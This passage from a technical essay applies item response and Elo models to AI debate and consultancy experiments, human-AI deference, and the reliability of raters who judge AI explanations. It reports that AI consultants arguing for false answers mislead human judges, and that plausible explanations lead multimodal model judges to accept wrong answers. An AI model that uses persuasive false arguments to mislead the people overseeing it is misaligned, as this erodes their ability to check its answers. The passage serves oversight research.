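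| Consultant argued for | Sessions | Correct before | Correct after | Change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% | +1.17 |
| False answer | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% | −0.96 |

GPT-4o was persuasive both when it argued for true answers (1.17 logits) and when it argued for false ones (0.96 logits). These effects nearly cancelled, and overall accuracy under consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

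In a debate the judge hears both arguments. If their effects add, the net gain is 1.17 − 0.96 = 0.21 logits, which would raise the debate judges from their initial 63.2% to about 68%. They reached 70.1%, a gain of 0.31 logits. The sum is therefore a reasonable first approximation, although debaters can also rebut each other, while a consultant faces no rebuttal. With this number of sessions, chance could explain the extra 0.1 logits and could also hide a moderate effect of rebuttal.

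### Nineteen judges and four kinds of session

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues fitted an early model of this kind in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their judges answered two-option questions about science fiction stories they had not read. The debaters had the full story and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop. The debaters and consultants were either GPT-4 or people, mostly from a university debate team. Nineteen people served as both judges and debaters, in 413 sessions.

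Judges were right in 84% of human debates and 74% of human consultancies. Because some judges are better than others and the mix of judges changed during the experiment, Michael and colleagues checked this difference with a *mixed-effects model*. Such a model estimates one effect for each setting, but treats the judges as draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's variance:

logit(P(correct)) = 1.8 + setting effect + judge's general skill + judge's extra skill in this setting

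The baseline is human debate, where an average judge has a logit of 1.8. The setting effect is the help term averaged over all arguments of one kind, relative to human debate. General skill has a variance of 0.2, and each of the other settings adds its own variance. The last three columns of the table convert the estimates to probabilities for an average judge and for judges one standard deviation below and above average, using the sum of the two variances.

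| Setting | Sessions | Correct verdicts | Setting effect | Added variance | Weaker judge | Average judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 0 | 0 | 79% | 86% | 90% |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | −0.7 | 0.3 | 60% | 75% | 86% |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | −0.5 | 0.6 | 60% | 79% | 90% |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 0.0 | 2.8 | 52% | 86% | 97% |

Replacing a human debate with a human consultancy roughly halves the odds of a correct verdict, since e^−0.7 is about 0.5. The p-value is 0.0487, so the 95% interval for the effect on the log-odds runs from about −1.4 to just below zero. An average judge's accuracy in human consultancies could therefore be between 60% and 86%.

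The setting effect of 0.0 means that the average judge did as well in AI consultancies as in human debates. It doesn't show that AI consultancy was as good as human debate, because judges in AI consultancies varied widely, and one who was a standard deviation below average did barely better than chance. This variation also explains why the average judge's accuracy of 86% is higher than the 80% of verdicts that were correct. A strong judge can be at most 14 points above 86%, but a weak one can be much further below it, and averaging over the whole bell curve gives about 78%. The variance of 2.8 between judges is a rough estimate, because 76 sessions come to only four per judge if all nineteen took part.

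The experiment also shows that an argument's persuasiveness can be negative. Judges began with little idea which answer was right. In 91% of debates, their initial probability for each answer was between 45% and 55%, a logit near zero. When GPT-4 argued for the true answer in a consultancy, judges were right 74% of the time, which makes its persuasiveness about 1.0. When it argued for the false answer, they were right 87% of the time, for a persuasiveness of −1.9. Its false arguments were so poor that judges took them as evidence for the other answer. Human consultants misled judges more often, in 40% of their dishonest sessions. The GPT-4 figures are for a 2023 model and may not hold for later ones.

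### Leaving out the question

The model has a term for the judge but none for the question. To justify this, Michael and colleagues compared the variance in verdicts across all sessions with the variance among sessions on the same question. If some questions were much harder than others, verdicts on the same question should agree more, so the variance within questions should be lower. They found that it was no lower, with variances in human debates of 0.15 within questions and 0.13 overall.

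This check had little chance of finding a difference. Human debates averaged 1.45 sessions per question, so no more than about 48 of the 107 questions had a second session. If half the questions were easy, with 95% correct verdicts, and half were two logits harder, with 73%, the variance would be 0.134 overall and 0.122 within questions. With 48 pairs of sessions, the standard error of the within-question variance is about 0.03, more than twice the difference between the two variances. The data are compatible with both equally hard questions and large differences in difficulty.

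*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* also uses mixed-effects models with a term for each judge but none for the claim. This omission is harder to justify, because its 896 sessions covered at most 121 claims, an average of at least seven sessions per claim. If the claims in debates happened to be easier than those in consultancies, the estimated advantage of debate would be too high. Even when the claims are balanced, ignoring their difficulty makes the other effects look smaller, because averaging S-shaped curves with different midpoints gives a flatter curve. If the claims' difficulties had a standard deviation of 1 logit, an effect of 0.5 logits would appear as about 0.43.

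In the paper's models, judges with mainstream prior beliefs had 0.70 times the skeptics' odds of a correct verdict after a consultancy and 1.10 times after a debate. The combined model puts the ratio between these two figures at 1.55, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 2.74. The paper suggests that debate evens out the two groups, but the interval includes 1, so the data do not rule out that belief mattered equally in both formats.

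### Debaters on the Elo scale

To compare many debaters, researchers have borrowed Elo ratings from chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first wins with probability:

P(first debater wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

This is the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model, with ratings in a different unit. The logit of a win is (E₁ − E₂) × ln(10)/400, so a lead of 100 points is about 0.58 logits, or a 64% chance of winning. A lead of 400 points is 2.3 logits, or 91%. The formula has no term for the judge because the same judge decides every match, so the ratings depend on that judge.

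Winning a debate only shows persuasiveness. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, therefore gave each debater one rating for arguing the correct answer and another for arguing the incorrect one. When a debater faces a copy of itself, the judge's accuracy depends only on the gap between these two ratings:

logit(P(correct verdict)) = 0.00576 × (correct rating − incorrect rating)

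A gap of 100 points gives 64% accuracy, and 200 points gives 76%. Adding 100 points to both ratings would make the debater more persuasive without making the judge more accurate.

The tournament had 20 debaters, built from four language models. Some versions wrote several arguments and submitted the one that another model scored as most persuasive. Nearly all the material came from the story collection that Michael and colleagues used, and GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. Debaters had higher ratings when they argued for the correct answer, and this gap was wider for the more persuasive debaters. Selecting for persuasiveness therefore made judging more accurate in debates. In consultancies, it helped the incorrect side more, and judging became less accurate.

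Khan and colleagues also compared human judges with language models. With the most persuasive debaters, human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after a consultancy and 60% with no arguments. For language models the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. Compared with no arguments, debate added 28 percentage points for both groups, but the gain in logits was 1.6 for people and 1.2 for language models. Whether people benefited more therefore depends on the unit, and a logistic model measures the gain in logits. Different judges also produced different ratings for the same debaters, so Elo ratings from different judges are not comparable.

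Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, used Elo ratings for debates on 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, which have no answer key. Before the debates, they asked four language models for their views on each question several times, in different wordings, and kept only those on which no model's view changed with the wording. They then rated the models separately for arguing for and against their own views, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge throughout. In some debates, the models chose which side to defend, a format Kenton and colleagues introduced in 2024 as "open debate". In that earlier work, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges.

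Debaters won more often when they argued for their own view. Holding a view may help a debater argue for it, but some positions may also be easier to defend. If all four models and the judge oppose breaking a promise in some dilemma, the side against breaking it will usually win whoever argues for it, and every debater arguing that side will be defending its own view. Having each debater argue both sides makes the overall ratings fair, but it does not remove this effect from the ratings split by whether debaters argued for their own view. Adding a term for the difficulty of each position would remove it, provided that the models disagreed on enough of the questions.

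When debaters took turns, the second speaker had an advantage, which an item response model could represent by adding a fixed bonus in logits. When GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model, it gave higher ratings to those that opposed the model's own view, particularly for clarity and relevance, although they had been less persuasive in the debates. Quality estimated from ratings and persuasiveness estimated from verdicts can therefore rank the same arguments in opposite orders, which suggests giving each its own parameter.

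### The audience as test taker

Elo ratings describe the debaters and leave out differences between listeners. In *item response models of persuasion*, the listener is the respondent, as a student is in a test, and the argument is the question. Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2022), in *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion*, used this version of the two-parameter model:

logit(P(listener is persuaded)) = listener's position × argument's polarity − argument's difficulty

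A listener's position is like a place on the political spectrum. *Polarity* is the argument's slope, and it can be negative. An argument with a polarity of 1 and a difficulty of 0 persuades 73% of listeners at +1 and 27% of listeners at −1. An argument with a polarity of 0 and a difficulty of −1 persuades 73% of listeners at every position. The same argument's persuasiveness can therefore vary between listeners, which a single help term does not allow.

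Kornilova and colleagues calculated polarity and difficulty from features of the text and its speaker, such as emotional words or the speaker's stance on abortion. This lets the model predict reactions to arguments that nobody has yet responded to. They tested it on arguments they had left out of the fit:

| Data | Listeners | Accuracy of full model | Without the difficulty term | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
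| Votes on an online debating site | 1,131 | 62.6% | 60.4% | 50.0% (guessing) |
| Responses to advocacy emails | 63,795 | 78.1% | 75.0% | 71.0% (each person's past response rate) |

On the debating site, the estimated positions separated liberals from conservatives, even though the model was fitted without data on anyone's politics. For a third dataset, readers' reactions to *New York Times* editorials, the paper used the simpler Rasch model, in which each reader has only a general openness to persuasion. It reports that some conservative readers were more resistant to persuasion. But the direction of this result is uncertain, because the paper interprets high values as resistance, while in its formula a high value means that a reader is easily affected.

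None of these models has a term for whether an argument is correct, so the same listener position that makes a judge accept a sound argument also makes the judge accept a false one with the same slant. An oversight model needs one parameter for how easily a judge accepts an argument and another for how well the judge recognizes the right answer.

### Judgment and deference

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, fitted a model with both of these parameters to an experiment that Bansal and colleagues published in 2021. In it, 1,338 people answered questions after seeing an AI system's answer, its confidence and in most conditions an explanation, and another 283 people answered alone. The questions asked whether book and beer reviews were positive, or came from the LSAT, a law school admission test. The model is:

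logit(P(correct)) = condition + question effect + judgment + s × (average pull + deference)

The sign s is +1 when the AI is right and −1 when it is wrong. *Judgment* is a person's overall accuracy in logits, averaged over the cases where the AI is right and where it is wrong. *Deference* is how much more than average the person's accuracy depends on whether the AI is right. As an example, suppose two people have equal judgment. For both, the condition, question effect and judgment add up to 0.5, and the average pull is 1.

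| Person | Correct when AI is right | Correct when AI is wrong | Overall, AI right 84% of the time | Overall, AI right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferent (+0.7) | 90% | 23% | 79% | 57% |
| Independent (−0.7) | 69% | 55% | 67% | 62% |

A judge who defers to the AI system looks more skilled when the system is good and less skilled when it is bad. If a model has only one skill parameter per judge, its skill estimates would include this effect and would not carry over to an AI system with a different error rate.

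In the real data, the standard deviation of judgment was 0.74 to 0.90 logits, depending on the task, and that of deference was 0.45 to 0.73. People varied between half as much and nearly as much in deference as in judgment. These figures come only from people who saw the AI's answers. Someone might do relatively badly on the questions the AI got wrong because they lack a particular skill those questions require, and the model would count this as deference. The answers of people who worked alone could show how much of the variation has that cause.

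On all three tasks, people using the AI did better on average than either people or the AI alone. On the LSAT questions, they got 69.3% right, compared with 58.2% for people alone and 65.0% for the AI alone. But the gain came entirely from questions the AI got right, where accuracy rose by 24.7 points. On questions it got wrong, accuracy fell by 14.2 points. Across the three tasks, the AI got 23 questions wrong, and people with its help did worse than people alone on every one. Riedl and Weidmann pooled the conditions with different explanations because Bansal and colleagues had found that explanations did not change accuracy. Their results therefore don't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the AI's advice as a whole.

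On the LSAT questions, people working with the AI beat the better of the two, people or AI, working alone by about 4 points. When Riedl and Weidmann used a question term to treat the 20 questions as a sample of all the questions the test could have asked, the 95% interval for this advantage ran from −2.1 to 9.9 points. The advantage is real for these 20 questions but might not appear with another 20. On the two review tasks, with 50 questions each, the interval stayed above zero.

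### Skill alone and skill with help

A judge who is good at answering questions may not be good at using an AI's answers. To separate the two, researchers have to observe the same person in both situations. Riedl and Weidmann used ChatBench, a dataset in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person first answered a few questions alone, usually three, and then nine more while chatting with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. The 396 questions appeared in both phases, with about 5 answers per question from people alone and 15 from people with an AI. The model has two equations:

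- Alone: logit(P(correct)) = solo skill − solo difficulty
- With AI: logit(P(correct)) = assisted skill − (solo difficulty + change in difficulty)

AI help can make one question much easier and hardly change another, so the item response model needs two difficulties for each question, one for answering without the AI and one for answering with it. Otherwise, people who happened to get questions that suit the AI would seem better at answering with its help than they are.

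People alone were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. The estimated average gain from working with an AI was 24 percentage points for GPT-4o and 16 for Llama. In a 2025 version of the paper, Riedl and Weidmann reported gains of 29 and 23 points. A statistical model with two skills per person predicted held-out answers clearly better than a model with one.

The correlation between solo skill and assisted skill is less certain. The main estimate is 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.54. Among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three, the estimate was 0.64, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.79. Three questions measure one person's skill imprecisely. The typical standard error of a person's solo skill was 0.91 logits, larger than the estimated standard deviation of 0.85 between people. The higher estimate is probably safer to use because it rests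 on better measurements. Even if the correlation were 0.79, solo skill would explain only 62% of the variance in assisted skill, so an oversight experiment that selects judges by how well they do alone will miss some of the best judges.

Riedl and Weidmann also report that AI help reduces the variance in skill between people by 59%, from 1.39 to 0.58. The standard deviation, which is in logits, fell by about 35%. They found that people with low solo skill gained most, but this is partly because the gain is assisted skill minus solo skill. With these variances, the gain would correlate at −0.84 with solo skill even if assisted and solo skill were unrelated. People who already do well also have less room to improve on a multiple-choice test.

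To study what makes someone good at working with an AI, Riedl and Weidmann had GPT-4.1 score people's messages for signs that the writer was thinking about what the AI knew and needed to be told. These scores predicted people's accuracy with the AI better than their accuracy working alone, although the interval for the difference, from 0.02 to 1.26 logits, barely excludes zero. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that a clearly written message might get a better reply even if the writer did no such thinking.

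Riedl and Weidmann argue that people did more than copy the AI, because accuracy also rose on questions the AI could not solve alone, by 0.80 logits compared with 1.40 on the others. But they count a question as one the AI "could not solve" if it was right in no more than half of its attempts. If the AI gets a question right 40% of the time, someone who would otherwise be right 25% of the time can gain by copying. The experiment by Bansal and colleagues is a cleaner test because the advice was fixed, so each AI answer was either right or wrong. In that experiment, people gained nothing when the AI was wrong. The difference between the two results might come from the conversation with the AI, as Riedl and Weidmann believe, or partly from their looser definition of what the AI could not solve.

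When people can copy an AI's answers, the response curve has a floor. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, assume that a person who cannot do a task submits the AI's answer. The person's chance of success therefore never falls below c, the AI's success rate on that task. This floor enters the model in the same way as the guessing floor on a multiple-choice test, but it can be far higher. When a person's skill equals the task's difficulty, an answer gives only (1 − c)/(1 + c) as much information about skill as it would without the floor. At c = 0.5 this is one third, so a test needs three times as many questions for the same precision.

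When the AI's answers are fixed, the floor is 1 on every question it gets right and 0 on every question it gets wrong. If every unsure judge copied the AI, the 42 book reviews it classified correctly would provide no evidence of judges' skill, leaving only the other 8. Real judges copy less consistently, but an experiment in which the AI is nearly always right will still measure their skill poorly.

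Researchers can estimate the floor before they recruit anyone by submitting the AI's own answers many times and counting how often they pass. If none of 29 attempts passes, the floor is below 10% with 95% confidence. Peh and colleagues point out that existing studies of people working with AI, including the one by Riedl and Weidmann, did not screen their tasks this way.

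## When quality, skill and difficulty cannot be told apart

Collecting more ratings makes estimates more precise, but no number of ratings can distinguish between two sets of parameter values that predict the same probabilities for the observed answers. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* if it has no such pair, so finding one pair is enough to show that a model is not identifiable.

Some of these failures are harmless, and researchers can resolve them with a convention, such as where to put zero on the scale. Others confuse quality with rater severity or item difficulty, and researchers have to change the study design to separate them. A bias that every rater shares is the worst case, because no set of ratings can reveal it.

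### Zero, unit and direction

In the Rasch family, the facets only add and subtract, so we can move a constant from one facet to another. Here are two sets of values for two explanation methods, two raters and two photographs:

| Parameters | One set of values | Another set |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of methods A and B | 1 and 0 | 3 and 2 |
| Severity of raters 1 and 2 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and 0.5 |
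| Difficulty of photographs 1 and 2 | 0.3 and −0.3 | 1.3 and 0.7 |

When rater 1 judges method A on photograph 1, the logit is 1 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 with one set of values and 3 − 1.5 − 1.3 = 0.2 with the other, so both give a 55% chance of acceptance. The two sets also give the same logit as each other for each of the other seven combinations. A model with three facets has two constants to fix, and each further facet adds one more. Setting the average of every facet except quality to zero fixes them all.

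In *GIM*, Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) had five language models judge AI systems' answers to 820 problems. They required the judges' effects to add up to zero, so each judge's severity is measured relative to the panel. The judges differed in raw leniency by up to 8.2 percentage points, and the model corrects for that. But if all five had been equally lenient, their effects would all have been zero and the model would have corrected nothing.

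Stanford AIMS Lab gives a general test of which conclusions hold regardless of such choices. A statement about a scale is meaningful only if it stays true after every permitted change of the scale. "A is 1 logit better than B" is true in both columns of the table, but "A is one and a half times as good as B" is true only in the right-hand column, so it is not meaningful.

Models with slopes also leave the unit and the direction of the scale open. With a slope of 1.5, a quality of 0.8 and a threshold of 0.2, the logit is 1.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.9, a 71% chance of acceptance. Two other sets of values give the same result:

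| | Slope | Quality | Threshold | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Different unit | 0.75 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Reversed direction | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.9 |

Setting the standard deviation of quality to 1 fixes the unit of the quality scale. If raters and criteria both have slopes, we could still double every rater's slope and halve every criterion's without changing the model's predictions. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* prevents this by requiring the logarithms of the raters' slopes to add up to zero, and those of the criteria's slopes to do the same. A rater with a slope of 2 is then twice as sensitive as the typical rater on that panel.

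Analysts usually fix the direction by allowing only positive slopes, as Patel and colleagues do. The model then cannot represent a rater who reads the scale backwards. In the study by Liedeker and colleagues, 1 was the best score, so a participant who missed this would give good explanations high numbers. A model with only positive slopes would treat that person as insensitive to quality.

Alternatively, researchers can keep such raters in the model by using anchors. They fix one explanation they know to be good at +1 and one they know to be bad at −1, which sets the zero, the unit and the direction of the scale and allows slopes to be negative. But the unit then depends on the distance between those two explanations, so if the bad one is not as bad as they thought, every other gap on the scale will look too large.

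### Raters who share no explanations

Suppose one group of raters judges only explanations A and B, and another group judges only C and D. They accept A 73% of the time, B and C 50%, and D 27%. At least two sets of values predict exactly these rates:

| | If both groups are equally severe | If group 2 is harsher |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of A and B | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Severity of group 1 | 0 | 0 |
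| Quality of C and D | 0 and −1 | 2 and 1 |
| Severity of group 2 | 0 | 2 |

The best explanation is A in one column and C in the other. Centering the severities does not help, because group 2 could still be harsher than group 1 by 0 logits, 2 logits or any other amount.

Psychometricians call such separate blocks of ratings *disconnected subsets*. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a page in the manual for John Linacre's Facets software, gives an example of two students in the same subset who differ by 2.34 logits, which is a sound estimate. The output also shows one of them 0.54 logits above a student in another subset, but this difference is arbitrary because the program has printed one of infinitely many solutions that fit equally well. The standard errors and fit statistics look normal, so analysts have to check for disconnected subsets separately.

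Averaging the raw ratings hides the problem. According to *Judging Plans and Facets*, comparing raw scores means assuming that all judges are equally severe, which is the case shown in the left-hand column of the table.

Disconnected subsets can arise by accident. *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity* describes pairs of raters who never change partners, so each pair has its own set of examinees. The same can happen in online studies where each participant rates one batch of explanations. Liedeker and colleagues avoided this by using 20 overlapping batches. If they had split the 85 explanations into seven separate batches, the ratings would have formed seven disconnected subsets.

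The remedy is to have raters score some of the same explanations. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* analyzes a clinical examination in which five raters scored 30 dental students. Two raters scored all 30, and the other three each scored a different ten, which took 90 of the 150 possible pairings of rater and student. Without the two raters who scored everyone, each student would still have had a score from only 30 pairings, a third of the work, but nobody could have told a harsh rater from a weak group of students. A single shared explanation is enough in principle to connect raters, though the estimates that depend on it will be imprecise.

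When the raters are language models, overlap takes only computing time. Patel and colleagues collected 203,800 of the 217,300 possible combinations of judge, problem and AI system. Once they had estimated the judges' effects, a score from any one of the five judges was typically within about 0.13 logits of the score from all five.

Sharing explanations does not connect raters if the answers are too uniform. According to the Facets manual, a unique solution exists if, for any two people A and B, A scores higher in some case and B scores higher in another, either directly or through a chain of other people. If every rater accepts every explanation in one half of a set and rejects every one in the other half, the best estimate of the gap between the halves is infinite.

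If the data have already been collected, analysts have to add an assumption. They can assume that both groups of raters are equally severe, which puts A 1 logit above C in the example. Or they can assume that both sets of explanations are equally good on average, which makes A and C equal and group 2 harsher by 1 logit. Winsteps suggests trying both.

Random assignment justifies either assumption only on average. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 logit and each group gets ten random explanations, the two groups' average qualities will typically differ by about 0.45 logits. Researchers can find the problem before collecting any data by making up ratings that follow the planned design and running them through the software, which will report any subsets.

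### One explanation for each input

When every explanation concerns a different input, connecting the raters is not enough to separate explanation quality from input difficulty. Winsteps' *Nested facet designs* describes an exam with seven essay prompts in which each candidate answers one. If Mary scores higher than George, she may be the better writer or may have had the easier prompt, and we could not tell which even if every rater scored every essay.

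Explanations of single predictions have this structure. Suppose raters with a skill of 0 give verdicts on two photographs, each with its own explanation. They are right 73% of the time on photograph 1 and 50% on photograph 2. Only quality minus difficulty affects these rates, so the explanation of photograph 1 may be the better one or the worse one:

| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 |
|---|---|---|
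| Correct with the explanation (observed) | 73% | 50% |
| *If both photographs are equally hard* | | |
| Difficulty and quality | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Correct without the explanation | 50% | 50% |
| *If photograph 2 is harder* | | |
| Difficulty and quality | −0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 |
| Correct without the explanation | 62% | 27% |

The two possibilities differ in what raters would do without an explanation, so a condition without explanations distinguishes them. It measures each input's difficulty directly and sets the zero point for explanation quality at no effect. A quality of 0.5 means that the explanation raises the log-odds of a correct verdict by 0.5, and a negative quality means that it makes a correct verdict less likely.

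The drawback is that someone has to judge every input without help. A person who has already seen a photograph will remember it, so different people usually have to judge it with and without the explanation. Those groups must be connected or randomly assigned. Asking the same person before and after, as in the debates about COVID-19 claims, is more efficient, but people may stick to their first answer.

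This remedy works only for verdicts, because nobody can rate the clarity of an explanation that isn't there. Researchers could instead show a stock explanation with every input, such as "the system considered all relevant features", and use its rating as the baseline. They would have to assume that the stock explanation is equally good for every input.

Explanations of neurons are also nested. A low score may mean that the description is poor, or that the neuron responds to several unrelated things that no short description covers. Oikarinen and colleagues compared five methods on the same neurons, so each neuron's difficulty affected all five methods and canceled out of the comparison. Labeling five explanations per neuron instead of one cost five times as much.

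When an input has several explanations, we can compare them with each other, but not with explanations of another input. For example, if we add 1 to the quality of all five descriptions of one neuron and 1 to that neuron's difficulty, all of the model's predictions stay the same. To compare individual descriptions across neurons, we also need evidence of how well each neuron can be described.

Oikarinen and colleagues' pilot suggests one such reference. For each neuron, they picked the category labeled in the image dataset that correlated best with the neuron's activation. A description that scores 0.20 is respectable if the best category scores 0.25, but poor if it scores 0.60. However, the reference depends on which categories are labeled. A neuron that responds to blue backgrounds would look hard to describe if the list contained only animals and objects.

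If none of this is possible, the remedies for the essay exam can still be used, but they have drawbacks. Treating all inputs as equally difficult gives a unique answer, but it makes explanations of easy inputs look better than they are. Assuming that each group of explanations has the same average quality is reasonable if explanations were assigned to inputs at random, but this is hard to defend for the heart-disease and mushroom explanations, which were not.

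Winsteps also describes *virtual equating*, in which experts take essays about half a logit apart on each prompt, then shift the prompts' scales until essays of equal merit line up. Specialists could do the same with explanations. The comparison between inputs would then depend on their judgment, and fitting the model would not test that judgment.

### How many raters for unknown labels?

The Dawid-Skene model has a version of the direction problem. Suppose 30% of explanations are correct, and a rater says yes to 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the incorrect ones. The rater then says yes to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41% of all explanations. If we swap the meanings of "correct" and "incorrect", 70% are correct, and the rater says yes to 20% of those and 90% of the rest. The total is still 41%, and the probability of every pattern of answers from several raters is also unchanged.

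Because of *label switching*, a model with two labels has two equivalent solutions, and a model with four labels, like those for agent actions in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, has 24.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) rules out the swapped solution by requiring every rater to say yes more often when the truth is yes than when it is no. The model allows for raters who answer almost at random, but unlike GLAD, it excludes raters who consistently answer backwards.

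A few cases with known answers are enough to identify the correct labeling without that restriction. If three raters who are each right 80% of the time all get a known case right, the odds favor the correct labeling by 4³, or 64 to 1.

Two raters leave a much bigger gap. They can produce four patterns of yes-or-no answers (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no). The four frequencies add up to 100%, so only three of them are free to vary. The model has five unknowns: a sensitivity and a specificity for each rater, and the prevalence. Here are four of the infinitely many solutions for two raters who both say yes in 34% of cases, both say no in 34% and split evenly in the rest:

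| Explanations that are correct | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Right 80% of the time | Right 80% of the time |
| 50% | Right 95% of the time | Right 70% of the time |
| 50% | Always right | Right 68% of the time |
| 70% | Says yes to 70% of correct and 4% of incorrect ones | Same as rater 1 |

Studies with two raters and no answer key are common. In Liu and colleagues' study, two researchers judged sparse autoencoder features by choosing among three answers, which gives eight free frequencies for estimating 14 unknowns. Their 70% agreement could come from two fairly good raters or from one excellent rater and one mediocre one.

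Three raters produce eight patterns of yes-or-no answers, so seven frequencies are free to vary. There are also seven unknowns, two for each rater plus the prevalence. To see how a third rater helps, take a simple case in which half the explanations are correct and each rater is equally accurate on correct and incorrect ones. Give each rater a score, d = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. For any two raters, the scores multiply:

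2 × agreement − 1 = d₁ × d₂

Raters 1 and 2 agree on 68% of cases, so d₁ × d₂ = 0.36. Suppose a third rater agrees with rater 1 on 77% of cases and with rater 2 on 62%. Then d₁ × d₃ = 0.54 and d₂ × d₃ = 0.24, and:

d₁² = 0.36 × 0.54 / 0.24 = 0.81

Therefore d₁ is 0.9, so rater 1 is right 95% of the time. Rater 2 is right 70% of the time and rater 3 is right 80% of the time. The square root could also be −0.9, which is label switching again. If rater 3 had been guessing, both products involving that rater would have been zero and the calculation would have failed.

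Having as many frequencies as unknowns does not prove that a solution is unique. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) proves uniqueness using a theorem by Joseph Kruskal. For two labels, three raters are enough up to label switching, except at special parameter values such as those of a rater who guesses. Three raters are also enough for four labels if they can choose among all four.

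Allman and colleagues also show that having fewer unknowns than free frequencies does not guarantee a unique solution. With three true labels and four raters who can only say yes or no, there are 14 unknowns and 15 free frequencies, yet infinitely many solutions fit. This affects the idea of adding "both are defensible" as a third true label. Three raters are enough if they can also answer "maybe". With only yes or no answers, four raters are too few, and the theorem guarantees a unique solution only with five or more.

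Medical researchers face the same problem with imperfect tests and have another solution. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* explains that a study needs three tests if it has one population, but can use fewer if it has two populations with different rates of disease. Similarly, two raters who judge two batches of explanations produce six free frequencies, which match the six unknowns in number (four for the raters and a prevalence for each batch).

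Researchers could create the second batch by planting false explanations among the real ones. They would have to assume that raters make errors at the same rates in both batches, an assumption that fails if the planted explanations are easier to spot.

*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues, 2019) showed that two raters per case can be enough if the raters overlap in the right way. For each label, at least one rater must almost never give that label wrongly, and this rater must share cases with the others. Nobody knows in advance who the good raters are, so Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that every pair of raters label some cases in common.

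These guarantees are for the basic Dawid-Skene model. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) says it is unclear whether versions that include input difficulty are identifiable.

All of these results also assume *conditional independence*, which means that once we know the true label, one rater's answer carries no information about another's. Without this assumption, the three raters' agreement rates are no longer products of their scores, because raters could also agree by making the same mistakes. If just two of the three raters have correlated errors on incorrect explanations, the model has eight unknowns but the data give only seven frequencies. If every pair of raters can have correlated errors on both labels, even five raters give only 31 frequencies for 31 unknowns.

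Ibrahim and colleagues call the assumption debatable but useful in practice. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) note in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* that a model with every pairwise correlation may not be identifiable, so researchers usually use outside knowledge to decide which tests are related. For instance, two antibody tests both depend on how many antibodies a patient has. For raters, the equivalent would be two language models from the same developer.

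### A preference that every rater shares

In the extreme case of correlated errors, raters always make the same mistakes. If three raters answer yes to the same half of the questions and no to the rest, the Dawid-Skene model estimates that all three are always right. Their answers would look exactly the same if a shared misconception made all three wrong on the same 20% of cases. A fourth rater with the same misconception would increase the model's confidence.

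Rating scales have the same problem. Suppose every rater rewards fluent writing. Explanation A is faithful but clumsy, and B is fluent but unfaithful:

| | Faithfulness | Bonus for fluency | Quality in the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| *If raters reward fluency* | | | |
| A | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *If raters reward only faithfulness* | | | |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The model estimates B's quality as 1 logit higher in both cases. This correctly describes how raters respond, but it doesn't measure faithfulness, even if the raters overlap completely, every method explains every input, and the Rasch model fits perfectly. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about benchmarks, where passing a test of additivity shows that the scores measure some quantity, but not necessarily the intended one.

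Measuring fluency separately and adding it to the model does not solve the problem. Fluent explanations may get higher ratings because raters reward fluency or because better explanations are also better written, and the model cannot separate these two causes. If some raters reward fluency more than others, a model with a fluency slope for each rater can estimate these differences, but any preference for fluency that all raters share stays in the quality estimates.

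*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured a preference that most of its raters shared. The raters were fourteen language models that can process images, and they judged answers to questions about medical images, charts and photographs. The main set had 180 answers, 96 wrong and 84 right. Each model saw the same image, question and answer with and without an explanation that supported the answer.

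| Explanation shown | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Reasoning written with the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

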